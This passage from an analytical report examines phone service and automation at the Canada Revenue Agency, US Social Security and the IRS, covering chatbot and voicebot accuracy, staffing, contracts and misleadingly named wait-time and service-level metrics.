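| Calls received | 24.8m | 32.2m |
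| Calls answered by call handlers | 12.5m | 10.4m |
| Calls accepted by the automated service | 7.1m | 14.2m |
| Calls deflected | 1.4m | 8.6m |
| Calls abandoned | 5.2m | 7.6m |
| Calls blocked | 16,000 | 48,000 |
| Average wait for a call handler | 15 min 11 s | 31 min 2 s |
| Average handle time | 16 min 9 s | 16 min 12 s |
| Hours spent handling calls | 3.4m | 2.8m |

Calls accepted by automation doubled in a year, while calls answered by staff fell by 17%. The automated service gained 7.1 million calls, and deflected calls rose by 7.2 million. Almost all of the growth in automation therefore seems to have come from callers who had no other choice, rather than from automation replacing staff.

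The CRA's average handle time rose by only three seconds. If automation had taken mostly easy calls, it should have risen more, as HMRC's did. Faster identity checks or some other change could have offset a small increase, but a rule that responds to the length of the queue would be expected to leave the average nearly unchanged, because it diverts easy and hard questions alike. Staff spent fewer hours on calls because there were fewer staff.

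Nobody knows how many of the deflected callers got what they needed. The auditors say that population growth and changes to taxes and benefits could explain the 30% rise in calls received, but also that people who gave up may have called again. Population growth could account for only a small part of a one-year rise that large. The CRA has since acknowledged that high demand led many people to call repeatedly. It receives 25 to 32 million calls a year but counts only 16 to 17 million from unique callers, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), so more than a third of its calls are repeats.

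The CRA reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its survey covered fewer than 2% of answered calls and excluded everyone who had failed to reach a call handler. Complaints about the contact centres rose from 1,673 in 2021-22 to 4,104 in 2024-25.

### Calls about the website

The CRA's website also generated calls. The auditors listened to a representative sample of recordings and found that 45% of the account-specific questions on the individual tax and benefit lines concerned MyAccount, the online portal for managing personal taxes. For example, callers had locked themselves out or met an error code. These calls are failure demand, and telling the callers to go online doesn't help because the online service is what they are having trouble with.

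Identity checks made these calls longer. Asking for personal details took five minutes on average, and more than 30 in some calls. In one recording, a 90-year-old was still struggling to find and remember the right answers after nine minutes. Sending a code to the caller's phone took two minutes on average.

The auditors recommended separating portal problems from tax questions. The CRA agreed to move people with login trouble up the queue, and it now lets locked-out users regain access online without calling. The online fix should help more than giving callers priority. Priority works well for small groups. The CRA's phone system prioritizes calls from area code 867, which covers Canada's three thinly populated territories, and the auditors' 17 calls from there met the 15-minute standard. But if nearly half of callers with account questions go to the front of the queue, they will mostly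 wait behind one another, and everyone else will wait longer.

### How often call handlers were right

The audit's most widely reported number was 17%, the share of accurate answers auditors got to general questions about individual taxes. It came from one of two tests, which had very different results.

In the first test, auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025, asking up to five general questions that didn't require access to anyone's account. In the second, they checked what call handlers had told callers in a representative sample of 153 recorded calls, 51 each from the individual tax, benefit and business tax lines.

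| Share of accurate answers | Auditors' own calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Call handlers did much better with the public's general questions than with the auditors', perhaps because the auditors asked harder ones, though the audit doesn't list its questions. The percentages in the middle column are also based on very few calls. Only about a fifth of answered calls involve general questions, which would be around ten of the 51 recordings for each line, so a couple of bad calls could change those percentages a lot.

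Callers get a right answer far more often than 17% of the time, because most ring about their own account. If a fifth of individual tax calls are general, and call handlers get 17% of those and 93% of the rest right, they are right about 78% of the time overall and give wrong information to more than one caller in five.

Accuracy has not necessarily collapsed since 2017. That year, auditors made 255 test calls using 17 general questions and got wrong answers 29% of the time, and 36% of the time on individual taxes. In that audit, they gave credit to a call handler who didn't know the answer but referred them to a more senior colleague. The results also depend heavily on which questions the auditors choose, since a single question about when interest starts on unpaid tax had an error rate of 84%.

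The CRA's reviewers, who check more than 100,000 recordings a year, put accuracy at 92% in 2025-26. When the auditors rechecked 51 of the CRA's earlier reviews, they mostly agreed about accuracy but found many answers incomplete. An answer that leaves out a deadline can harm a taxpayer as much as a wrong one. The CRA had rated all the business tax calls in that sample accurate and complete, but the auditors considered only half of them complete.

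Call handlers had little incentive to take more care. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of their performance score, while handle time and keeping to their schedule made up 45%. The CRA spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls in 2024-25, but only 2,200 hours on the coaching, feedback and training that followed.

### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors also tested Charlie, a chatbot that the CRA put on its website in February 2020. At the time of the test, Charlie matched typed questions to prewritten answers and could not see anyone's account. The auditors gave it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI chatbots, which they did not name, answered five correctly.

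Six questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is right. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random from everything the public asks, the 95% confidence interval for a chatbot's true accuracy would run from about 4% to 78% with two correct answers, and from 36% to more than 99% with five. These ranges overlap so much that the test alone can't establish that the public chatbots were better.

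Even a handful of questions can, however, expose a gap in what a chatbot covers. Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that the CRA had loaded Charlie only with general information on personal income tax, so it had trouble with business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). By her account, at least two of the six questions, and possibly the two on benefits, were outside what Charlie covered. The public chatbots had no such limit. A business owner could not have known about Charlie's limit before asking, and a reply of "I only cover personal income tax" would have done less harm than a wrong answer.

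meadowlakeNOW quoted Hogan saying that Charlie, at 33%, was "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" with a question about personal taxes. Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) went further, reporting that taxpayers were more likely to get an accurate response from the chatbot than from a call handler.

The evidence doesn't show that Charlie was more accurate than the call handlers. Charlie's 33% covers all three subjects equally, while the call handlers' 17% covers only the one on which they did worst. In the auditors' results, call handlers averaged about 42% across the same three subjects. Charlie was asked only six questions, so this doesn't prove that the call handlers were more accurate either. But they could also deal with account questions, which make up about four-fifths of calls and which Charlie could not answer.

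### What Charlie cost, and what replaced it

The CRA has spent more than C$18 million on Charlie since 2018-19, including C$13.67 million on salaries and C$3.21 million on consultants, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’*. Charlie has received more than 18 million questions, so each has cost about C$1. That would be cheap if most of the answers were right and saved a phone call. Charlie at one point met the CRA's 70% accuracy threshold in internal tests, which would still leave up to three in ten answers wrong, and there is no published count of how many users phoned anyway.

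In November 2025 the CRA moved Charlie to generative AI, so it now composes answers instead of choosing them from a script, and widened its range of topics. In the agency's tests before release, the new version was about 90% accurate. The auditors had tested the old scripted version, so their result is almost no guide to the current one. The headline of the National Post's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), published that December, nevertheless described the chatbot as new and wrong most of the time.

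The CRA says it cannot confirm the new version's accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction, but a random sample would be enough. Checking 400 answers would measure an accuracy of around 90% to within about three percentage points, and the CRA already checks far more recorded phone calls than that every year. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot had more than 445,000 sessions and received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. If the 90% accuracy holds in real use, about 66,000 of those questions got a wrong answer during tax season.

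### Rehiring, and the recovery

On 2 September 2025, Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne gave the CRA 100 days to fix its phone delays. Global News (2025) reported that the agency extended the contracts of about 850 call handlers and rehired a few hundred more. It also reported that the CRA had been answering 35% of unique callers before the plan and answered 77% of incoming calls in the week of 29 September.

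The plan also included AI and other digital improvements, but the generative version of Charlie arrived more than a month after the CRA had passed its 70% goal. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, attributes the improvement to the contract extensions. As at HMRC, the queue shrank when the agency had enough staff to answer calls.

The CRA then hired about 1,700 temporary call handlers for the 2026 filing season. It received 6.5 million calls between late February and the end of April and answered over 75% of unique callers, with a peak of 83%. This is a real recovery, but the new figure is not directly comparable with the audit's 18%, which is the share of calls answered within 15 minutes. The new figure has no time limit, and a person who calls five times and gets through once presumably counts as answered. The CRA's announcement of the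 results doesn't include the average wait or the number of deflected calls.

Melanie Serjak, the assistant commissioner in charge of most of the CRA's contact centres, said the agency would hold to 70% but that answering every call was "just not sustainable" (CP24, *No, the CRA will ‘never’ answer 100% of your calls, administrator says*, 2025). Complaints to the ombudsperson still rose by 27% in 2025-26 (Niari, *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*, 2026). That year includes the summer before the rehiring, when phone service was very poor, and people also complained about slow processing, so the increase doesn't show that phone service failed to recover.

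### The phone contract

The government's bill for the CRA's phone system kept growing while the agency was short of call handlers. Shared Services Canada, which buys technology for federal departments, signed a ten-year contract with IBM in 2015 for the CRA and two other departments. The contract was worth $50 million at the start and $190 million by June 2025, and the auditors expected it to reach $214 million by 2027.

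According to Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the $50 million was also the minimum the government had guaranteed to pay, so the growth to $190 million is not all overspending. But most of the increase came through 18 amendments, four of them before the CRA had started using the system. One, in April 2017, sharply raised the price of the IVR, call recording and data storage. Neither the CRA nor Shared Services Canada could confirm that IBM's invoices matched what they had used.

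Hogan followed this with an audit of the contract itself in October 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026), Shared Services Canada gave bidders instructions that left out part of the cost of storing data. The article says the department knew about the error but amended the contract later instead of correcting the error first. It puts the cost at $52 million, three times the budget, but doesn't explain how this relates to the $190 million.

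The CRA also never fully adopted the system's scheduling module, which it was paying for. When a call handler's break or training session moved by 15 minutes or more, someone had to send an email and someone else had to type in the change. The CRA's traffic team received more than 180,000 such emails in 15 months. Bell Canada won the contract for a replacement system in July 2025, and the CRA planned to move to it in autumn 2026.

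### AI for the call handlers

The CRA wants to use AI on the new system to help callers, and to help staff during and after calls. Serjak told MPs that automation and more standardised training would make call handlers' answers more accurate. Because of its budget, the CRA has cut its quality checks from eight calls per handler each month to five, and it is also automating part of these reviews.

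There is a reasonable case for giving call handlers better search tools. The auditors' 150 test calls to the general lines averaged 17.3 minutes with a call handler, including 4.6 minutes on hold while the call handler looked something up or transferred the call. If AI halved the hold time, it would shorten those calls by about 13%. But the auditors asked only general questions, which make up a minority of real calls. Checking callers' identity with a texted code instead of personal questions needs no AI and saves about three minutes per check.

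Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in privacy and digital technology, argued that the CRA should find out why its call handlers get answers wrong before it starts large AI projects, because chatbots depend on accurate data from those handlers. Adegboyega Ojo of Carleton University was more favourable. He said people need machines to help them remember things like tax rules, though he wanted specialists to take the complicated questions and humans to oversee the system. Both spoke to The Canadian Press for *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (CFJC Today, 2025).

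Gruzd's claim about data is weaker for a chatbot that draws on published guidance, and the public chatbots got five of the six questions right without learning from the CRA's phone staff. His advice to find the cause first is still sound. Hogan blames both a lack of tools and a culture that undervalues accurate answers. AI could help with the tools, but it would not change a scoring system that rewards short calls. A call handler under pressure to finish may read out the first suggestion on the screen without checking it.

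The ombudsperson, François Boileau, also supports AI that helps call handlers understand a problem and see what the CRA has told people in similar situations. In The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026), he said he wants humans to keep making the decisions on people's tax accounts. The CRA could test such a tool fairly cheaply by giving it to some call handlers and not others, then comparing the accuracy and completeness of their answers in the recordings it already reviews.

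## US Social Security: an AI system on the national phone line

HMRC and the CRA shortened their queues mainly by adding call handlers, before their newer AI systems arrived. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits, put a voicebot on its national 800 number in April 2025, during its largest one-year staff cut on record. Its workforce fell from 57,384 in January 2025 to 49,880 a year later, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank. That makes SSA a more direct test of whether automation can make up for missing staff. Its phone service improved, but in July 2025 it also moved about 1,000 people from its local field offices to the phones.

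### What a caller hears

SSA has run the 800 number on a cloud phone platform since August 2024. The old system could hold about 12,000 calls across all its queues before callers got a busy message, while some single queues on the new one can hold 40,000. Longer queues let more people wait but don't get them an answer any sooner. The platform also offers callbacks and lets callers complete some simple tasks without staff, such as getting proof of their benefits, ordering a replacement Medicare card or checking on a claim.

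The voicebot opens by asking "How can I help you today?", and callers reply in their own words. It then picks from its answers to 74 common questions. A caller who wants to speak to a person can say "agent", according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, a large membership organisation for older Americans. One of the voicebot's answers mentions this option, but only for people who can't apply online or are calling about survivors' or death benefits.

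AARP called about 25 times to test the voicebot. On some calls, the voicebot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money, which has different rules. When AARP asked how to estimate a benefit, the voicebot recommended SSA's website in general terms. When AARP asked again, it said estimates were available there, but most of its answer was about how to apply.

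Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who wanted to know whether SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The voicebot told the client about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. It cut off other clients because it had treated their questions as answered. Dama also said the voicebot had improved dramatically since its launch.

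Still, 25 unscientific calls and a lawyer's examples can't establish an error rate, and SSA has had about a year since then to improve the voicebot.

Wrong answers and cut-offs are worse for people who struggle to explain themselves on the phone. For *In the last year, it’s gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026) interviewed 52 specialists who help disabled people claim benefits. They held the interviews between July and September 2025, when the voicebot was only a few months old. The researchers recommend letting callers, particularly those with communication disabilities, bypass the AI system for a traditional menu or a person.

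### What happened to 94 million calls

The best evidence on the phone line comes from the December 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. The audit covers fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

| Outcome | Calls | Share of calls received |
|---|---|---|
| Handled by automation | 35m | 37% |
| Handled by SSA employees | 33m | 35% |
| Abandoned | 23m | 25% |
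| Blocked by a busy line | 3m | 3% |

About 26 million calls therefore ended without any service. Callers abandoned 21.3 million of them after asking for a person, and another 3 million got a busy message. Adding these two groups to the 33 million calls that staff handled gives about 57 million attempts to reach a person, of which 58% succeeded. HMRC, which calculates its rate in much the same way, reached 71.5% in 2024-25.

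SSA counts some calls as abandoned even though the caller never gave up. If it has not returned a call by the end of the day, it cancels the callback rather than carrying it over to the next day, and records the call as abandoned. It also counts a call as abandoned if it rings the person back three times and gets no answer.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported that automation handled an average of about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure is too high because SSA counted menu responses instead of calls until it corrected its method in April 2025, and it never restated the earlier months. A footnote in its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* confirms that the fiscal 2025 total of 35 million includes seven months counted the old way.

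September 2025 is a better guide. Automation handled 1.6 million of the 5.1 million callers SSA served that month, according to AARP, which is still more than five times the 2024 average. Some of the difference between 2.9 million and 1.6 million also reflects lower call volume. Calls had surged in early 2025 after Congress passed the Social Security Fairness Act, which affected over 3.2 million people's benefits.

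The same counting problem affects SSA's claim to have served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025 than the year before. A 65% increase to 68 million means that SSA served about 41 million callers in fiscal 2024. The number recorded as served by automation grew by about 31 million, more than the whole increase, so by that count SSA's employees served fewer callers than the year before. But the performance report gives a fiscal 2024 total of only 31.8 million. On that figure, SSA more than doubled the number of callers it served, and its employees served more callers too. The auditors did not check the 2024 data, so it isn't clear which total is right.

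It's also unclear how many callers "served" by automation got what they needed. SSA counts a call as abandoned in the automated system if the caller leaves without giving a response or completing a task, which happened 3.8 million times between May and September. SSA would apparently count a caller who asked a question, got an irrelevant answer about railroad pensions and hung up as served, because the caller had given a response.

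SSA doesn't survey these callers. The 87% of survey respondents who said SSA had resolved their issue on first contact had all spoken to an employee. Anyone else can leave feedback through a form on SSA's website that covers all SSA services. SSA does review transcripts of calls with the automated system. It could check a random sample of them to see whether the answers fitted the questions, and count how many of those callers called again within a week.

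### How the average came to seven minutes

SSA's average speed of answer was seven minutes in September 2025. Callers who stayed on hold that month waited an average of 19 minutes for an employee, and callers who chose a callback waited 62 minutes. The average speed of answer can be lower than both waits because SSA records a wait of zero for anyone who accepts its first callback offer.

If 37% of callers held for 19 minutes and the other 63%, who took callbacks, counted as zero, the average would be seven minutes. The share who held was probably somewhat lower than 37%, because SSA does count the time people spend on hold before accepting a later callback offer. Over the year, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who held and 23.8 million through callbacks, so 28% held. If the same share held in September, callers waited an average of about 50 minutes between asking for a person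 and speaking to one.

An hour's wait for a callback is less burdensome than an hour on hold, because the caller can do something else. But a caller with poor mobile reception or a job that bans phones may miss the callback.

This way of counting also lets the average fall without anyone getting help sooner. Suppose 100 callers each face an hour's wait. The average speed of answer is 30 minutes if 50 of them accept a callback immediately, and six minutes if 90 do.

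SSA's targets confirm that its "average speed of answer" isn't an ordinary average wait. For fiscal 2026 it aimed for an average speed of answer of six minutes and a "service level" of 33% within ten minutes, up from 13.9% in fiscal 2025. If the other 67% of callers waited at least ten minutes, the average would be at least 6.7 minutes, even if everyone else got through instantly. The two targets must therefore be based on different waits or different callers.

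### Accurate figures with the wrong name

SSA used to publish more of this information. In March 2025 it added 13 measures to its performance website, including hold times and callback waits. In July it removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls handled by automation, and the share of calls answered within various times. SSA staff told the auditors that the changes reflected what each leadership thought most important, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners during the fiscal year. Frank Bisignano, commissioner since May 2025, told lawmakers he had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*.

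Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had her staff call the 800 number that June and wait for a person without accepting a callback. Their waits averaged an hour and 45 minutes, and many calls dropped. The inspector general later put that month's average hold at 64.5 minutes, while SSA's average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes. Warren asked for an independent audit, and Bisignano agreed.

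The auditors recalculated SSA's published figures from the phone platform's data and got the same results, so they called the figures accurate. They also explained that callbacks were counted as zero wait and that the waiting times left out people who hung up or got a busy signal. They did not say whether the average speed of answer was a good measure of what callers experience.

SSA treated the audit as a vindication and said in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) that it had cut "the average wait time from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes". Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had "lied about call wait times" and that the true waits were more than three times as long. *Fact Checking the Frankster 2.0*, a critique by the advocacy group NCPSSM, quotes Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at the Center on Budget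 and Policy Priorities, calling the agency's claims a "statistical sleight of hand".

Warren and Romig are right that calling the measure a wait time is misleading, although SSA calculated it correctly. The audit doesn't show whether Bisignano meant to deceive anyone, but SSA still called it a wait time in that press release after receiving the auditors' explanation of the difference.

SSA is right, however, that service improved, even without counting callbacks as zero wait time. Average time on hold fell from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 minutes in September 2025, after reaching 100 minutes in January. Callback waits fell from 109 minutes to 62, and calls abandoned in the queue fell from 1.6 million a month to 911,000.

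### A thousand people from the field offices

The auditors attributed the improvement to the new platform and to moving staff. Their monthly figures help separate the effects of the two. The staff column counts employees available to answer the 800 number.

| | Callers served | Average speed of answer | Phone staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4.6m | 12.7 min | 4,672 |
| January 2025 | 7.1m | 29.7 min | 4,518 |
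| March 2025 | 7.7m | 19.7 min | 4,361 |
| May 2025 | 5.1m | 11.6 min | 4,099 |
| June 2025 | 4.9m | 13.3 min | 4,052 |
| July 2025 | 5.3m | 7.5 min | 5,032 |
| August 2025 | 5.3m | 8.7 min | 4,971 |
| September 2025 | 5.1m | 7.0 min | 4,899 |

Between January and May, the average recorded wait (the "average speed of answer") fell by more than half, although SSA lost 9% of its phone staff. Automation may have contributed, but so did the end of the surge in calls and SSA's turning away of many callers during it. The busy rate averaged 29.4% in March and 15.4% in April, compared with about 6% for the year. As at the CRA, blocking calls shortens the recorded wait for those who get through.

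By June, SSA had 13% fewer people answering phones than in October. Waits had started to rise again, even though SSA served fewer callers than in May. In July, it added about 1,000 field-office employees to its phone staff, an increase of 24%. The average time to answer fell by 44% in a month, and SSA served 9% more callers. The average hold fell from 64.5 minutes in June to about 22 minutes in August.

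This suggests that staffing caused most of the July improvement. The voicebot had been running since April, so its launch can't explain a sudden change three months later. A small increase in staff also has a large effect on an overloaded queue. But this isn't proof, because SSA could have improved the voicebot or changed how it routed calls in the same month, and there was no similar phone line without extra staff to compare. The auditors did not verify the staffing numbers or estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra staff and how much from the new platform.

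SSA reassigned the first 500 employees without notice and against their will, then doubled the number within days, according to Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025). Jessica LaPointe, who leads the union council for field-office workers, said the reassignments disproved Bisignano's view that technology could replace staff. SSA replied that it could reassign up to 4% of field-office staff only because of the new platform.

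The platform connects the field offices to the 800 number, which makes it easier to share staff. But SSA hasn't shown that automation freed up time for field-office employees to take these calls. They do no field-office work on days when they answer the 800 number, so someone else has to serve visitors and process claims, or the work has to wait.

### The work that waited

SSA managers told the auditors that they were monitoring field-office waits and had found no major problems. The auditors did not examine field offices, so they could not say whether the phone improvement had made service worse there.

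SSA reassigned another 500 people from field offices in December 2025 and up to 800 from processing centres and support units in January 2026, then added staff from disability, finance and technology teams in February. The total is unclear. AFGE, the main union for SSA employees, says SSA has reassigned more than 2,500 people to the 800 number. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives roughly 2,000 for 2025, but that figure includes moves to all direct-service jobs.

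Several of the employees moved to the phones in early 2026 said they received only three hours of training. Many of them normally process claims and never speak to the public. They were supposed to get simple calls, but some soon faced callers who were in prison, were partway through the immigration process, or spoke only Spanish. An SSA official said it was "just not true" that staff weren't getting the necessary training, and a spokesperson said staff could transfer hard calls to more experienced colleagues. Both accounts appear in Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026).

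One field-office employee told Nextgov that most callers wanted to know why SSA hadn't processed their claim or paperwork, and that the people who normally did that work were answering phones. If that is common, SSA is causing some of the calls by moving staff off claims to answer phones, which is a form of failure demand.

The evidence on whether other work suffered is mixed. The average wait for people visiting field offices fell from 30 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 23 minutes in fiscal 2025, and the number of cases pending at processing centres fell slightly, from 5.13 million to 5.05 million. Neither measure includes the wait for an appointment. More than half of the retirees and survivors applying for benefits in August 2025 waited over a month for one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Long waits for appointments were already a problem in May, before the reassignments,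 so the reassignments can't have been the only cause. Field offices also had about 12 million unfinished transactions late in 2025.

SSA also moved all 1,231 field offices to the new platform in fiscal 2025. A caller who waits too long for a local office may now reach an employee in another one, who often can't act on the case and can only send a message to the right office. Sharing calls this way uses staff more evenly and works well for questions any employee can answer, but it works badly for cases that need the person who has the file.

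In May 2026, advocates for benefit claimants said this was one of their main problems. The National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates' *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) reports a survey of 187 advocates, in which more than 70% said they typically needed at least three contacts to resolve a client's issue. An advocate in Vermont wrote that waits might be falling but "callers are not getting help once they get through". Advocates handle unusually difficult cases and the survey was not a random sample, so 70% is not an estimate for all callers. But a short wait and a list of 74 answers do little to help with these difficult cases.

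### The 2026 results

SSA reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, beating its six-minute target. Automation handled 40% of calls, and no caller got a busy signal in the last six months of the year, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's October announcement. The counting error inflated automation's 37% share for fiscal 2025, so the real increase was probably larger than three percentage points. Automation has also spread to local offices, where every caller now has a self-service option, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

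The size of the improvement depends on which 2024 figure SSA uses for comparison. During 2026 it used three.

| Announcement | Figure for 2024 | Newer figure | Claimed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 42 min | Under 7 min (April 2026) | 84% |
| June 2026 | 34 min | 8 min (year to date) | 75% |
| August 2026 | 34 min | 0.6 min (July 2026) | 98% |
| October 2026 | 28 min | 5.6 min (fiscal 2026) | Almost 80% |

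The October comparison is the fairest because it compares two full-year averages. The 42 minutes was the average for November 2023, the worst month of fiscal 2024, although NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026) presents it as the figure for the year. In June the Social Security Administration (2026) gave 34 minutes for "2024", and in August the Social Security Administration (2026) gave the same number for fiscal 2024, but its own performance report gives 27.6 minutes for that fiscal year. The average had already fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024, the last month of the fiscal year, and 5.6 minutes is a reduction of about half from that level.

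Even with the callback rule, the July 2026 figure of 0.6 minutes suggests that most callers got through quickly. At the time of the audit, SSA offered callbacks only when it expected a wait of more than five minutes, so people who declined one would usually have held for about that long or longer. If every caller had faced such a wait, no more than about 12% could have stayed on hold without pushing the average above 0.6 minutes, whereas 28% stayed on hold in fiscal 2025. This inference assumes that SSA has not changed its callback rule and that people have not become much more willing to accept callbacks.

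Nobody outside SSA can say how much of this was due to automation, because the agency no longer publishes how long callers hold or wait for a callback, and it had moved well over 1,000 additional people to the phones by early 2026. Critics told the Associated Press that the gains came partly from temporary staffing shifts that moved the bottlenecks elsewhere. Bisignano responded by comparing the critics to people who boo at Yankee Stadium even when the team is winning.

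The backlog of new disability claims has fallen by 23% since fiscal 2024, and the average decision takes 40 fewer days. But during fiscal 2026 the backlog grew from 885,000 to 911,000, although SSA had planned to reduce it to 815,000. State agencies do most of the work on these claims, so the phone reassignments may have contributed little to the increase.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Reports* (2026) lists no new review of phone service through mid-July. The office planned to start an audit in January 2026 to check whether SSA had properly assessed its field offices' service, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 2nd Quarter Office of Audit Work Plan* (2025). If that audit covers the period after July 2025, it could help fill the largest gap in the first phone audit.

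SSA lost nearly 1,300 contact representatives, the employees who help callers and visitors, in the year to January 2026. By February it was taking applications for replacements at several locations, and it reportedly planned to add 1,000 employees during the year, at least 700 of them in customer service.

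## The US tax agency: voicebots during a 27% staff cut

Social Security shortened its phone queue by moving staff onto the phones, but the IRS reduced the staff time spent on calls. Its workforce fell from about 102,000 before the 2025 filing season (the months up to mid-April when most Americans file their tax returns) to about 74,000 at the start of the 2026 season, and it had its remaining call handlers spend more of their time on letters and case files. They answered 9.9 million calls in the 2026 season, 20% fewer than the year before. Voicebots took 27.6 million calls but completed only 17% of them.

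These figures come from the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027*, published in June 2026. The Advocate, Erin Collins, heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service and reports directly to Congress. She criticises the phone service but credits the IRS with a smooth filing season for most people, because computers processed their returns and refunds without staff help.

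The 2025 season is a demanding baseline because the IRS then had its largest workforce in many years, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Taxpayer Services, the division that runs the main phone lines, shrank by 21% during 2025, from 42,122 employees to 33,264 (Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*).

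### What the voicebots can do

The IRS launched a voicebot for questions about pandemic payments in 2021. In January 2022 it put another on its collection lines, which serve people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. That voicebot answered common questions without checking who was calling, so it couldn't discuss anyone's account. In June 2022 the IRS added one that confirms callers' identities and can then set up or change a payment plan or take a payment. The dates come from *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that tested the IRS's collection chatbot but not its voicebots.

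The IRS had 11 voicebots and two chatbots by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS counted over 5 million uses of them in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in the 2025 season. The large increase therefore came while the IRS had plenty of staff. During the staff cut, voicebot calls grew by only 4%, although the IRS now has voicebots on 28 of its roughly 100 public lines.

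In the 2026 season, voicebots completed about 4.7 million calls (17%) and transferred about 12.7 million (46%) to call handlers. Another 14% of calls disconnected, and the National Taxpayer Advocate doesn't say what happened to the remaining 23%. Call handlers answered only 9.9 million calls from all sources, so at least 2.8 million of the transferred calls can't have reached one.

Collins takes the high transfer rate as a sign that the voicebots need improvement. But some transfers are the right result, because the caller needs a person and the voicebot has at least found out why she is calling. The 17% is the share of calls the IRS considers complete, not the share in which the caller got a correct answer.

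### Three percentages for the same phone lines

In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), taxpayers made almost 104 million calls to the IRS, and call handlers answered about 30 million, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reports 68 million attempted calls, of which slightly more than 28 million were answered. Voicebot calls probably explain most of the difference of about 35 million in total calls, since voicebots took 26.6 million calls in the 2025 filing season alone.

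The IRS has long judged its phone service by its "level of service", which it calculates as

level of service = (A + M) ÷ (A + M + Q + B + E + D)

where A is the number of calls that call handlers answered, M is informational messages, Q is callers who hung up in the queue, B is busy signals or calls the network failed to complete, E is calls during emergency closures, and D is disconnections.

The formula leaves out callers who never join a queue and calls that stay with a voicebot, and it counts an informational message as an answered call. The IRS's headline figure is based mainly on its Accounts Management lines, about 30 phone lines that deal with refunds, notices and account problems.

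For those main lines in the 2026 season, the same 6.9 million answered calls produce three very different percentages.

| Measure | Calls in the denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level of service | About 9.5m | 73% |
| Share of calls answered, without voicebot calls | 11.8m | 59% |
| Share of all calls answered | 32.8m | 21% |

The 9.5 million is an estimate worked backwards from the 73%, without accounting for informational messages. The level of service excludes roughly 2.3 million of the 11.8 million calls that didn't go to a voicebot, probably largely because the callers gave up before joining a queue. Across all IRS lines, call handlers also answered 21% of calls (9.9 million of 48.1 million), but the level of service was only 56%.

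The 21% figure has problems too. It counts callers as unanswered even if a voicebot gave them everything they needed. It may also count some callers twice, because Collins appears to have added voicebot calls from a separate report to the main call count. If every transferred caller appears in both counts, the true share for all lines is about 28%.

The 59% doesn't reflect the decline in service. In the 2025 season, call handlers answered 8.9 million of the 15.3 million calls that didn't go to voicebots, or 58% by the same calculation. Voicebots then took 2.8 million more calls on the main lines, which shrank the denominator. The percentage therefore barely changed, even though staff answered 2 million fewer calls and the average hold rose from three minutes to eight.

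The "level of service", like Social Security's "average speed of answer", is calculated correctly but has a misleading name. The National Taxpayer Advocate objects to it mainly because it measures whether someone answered the call, not whether the caller's problem was resolved. The main lines again scored much higher in the 2025 filing season (87%) than over the whole fiscal year (60%).

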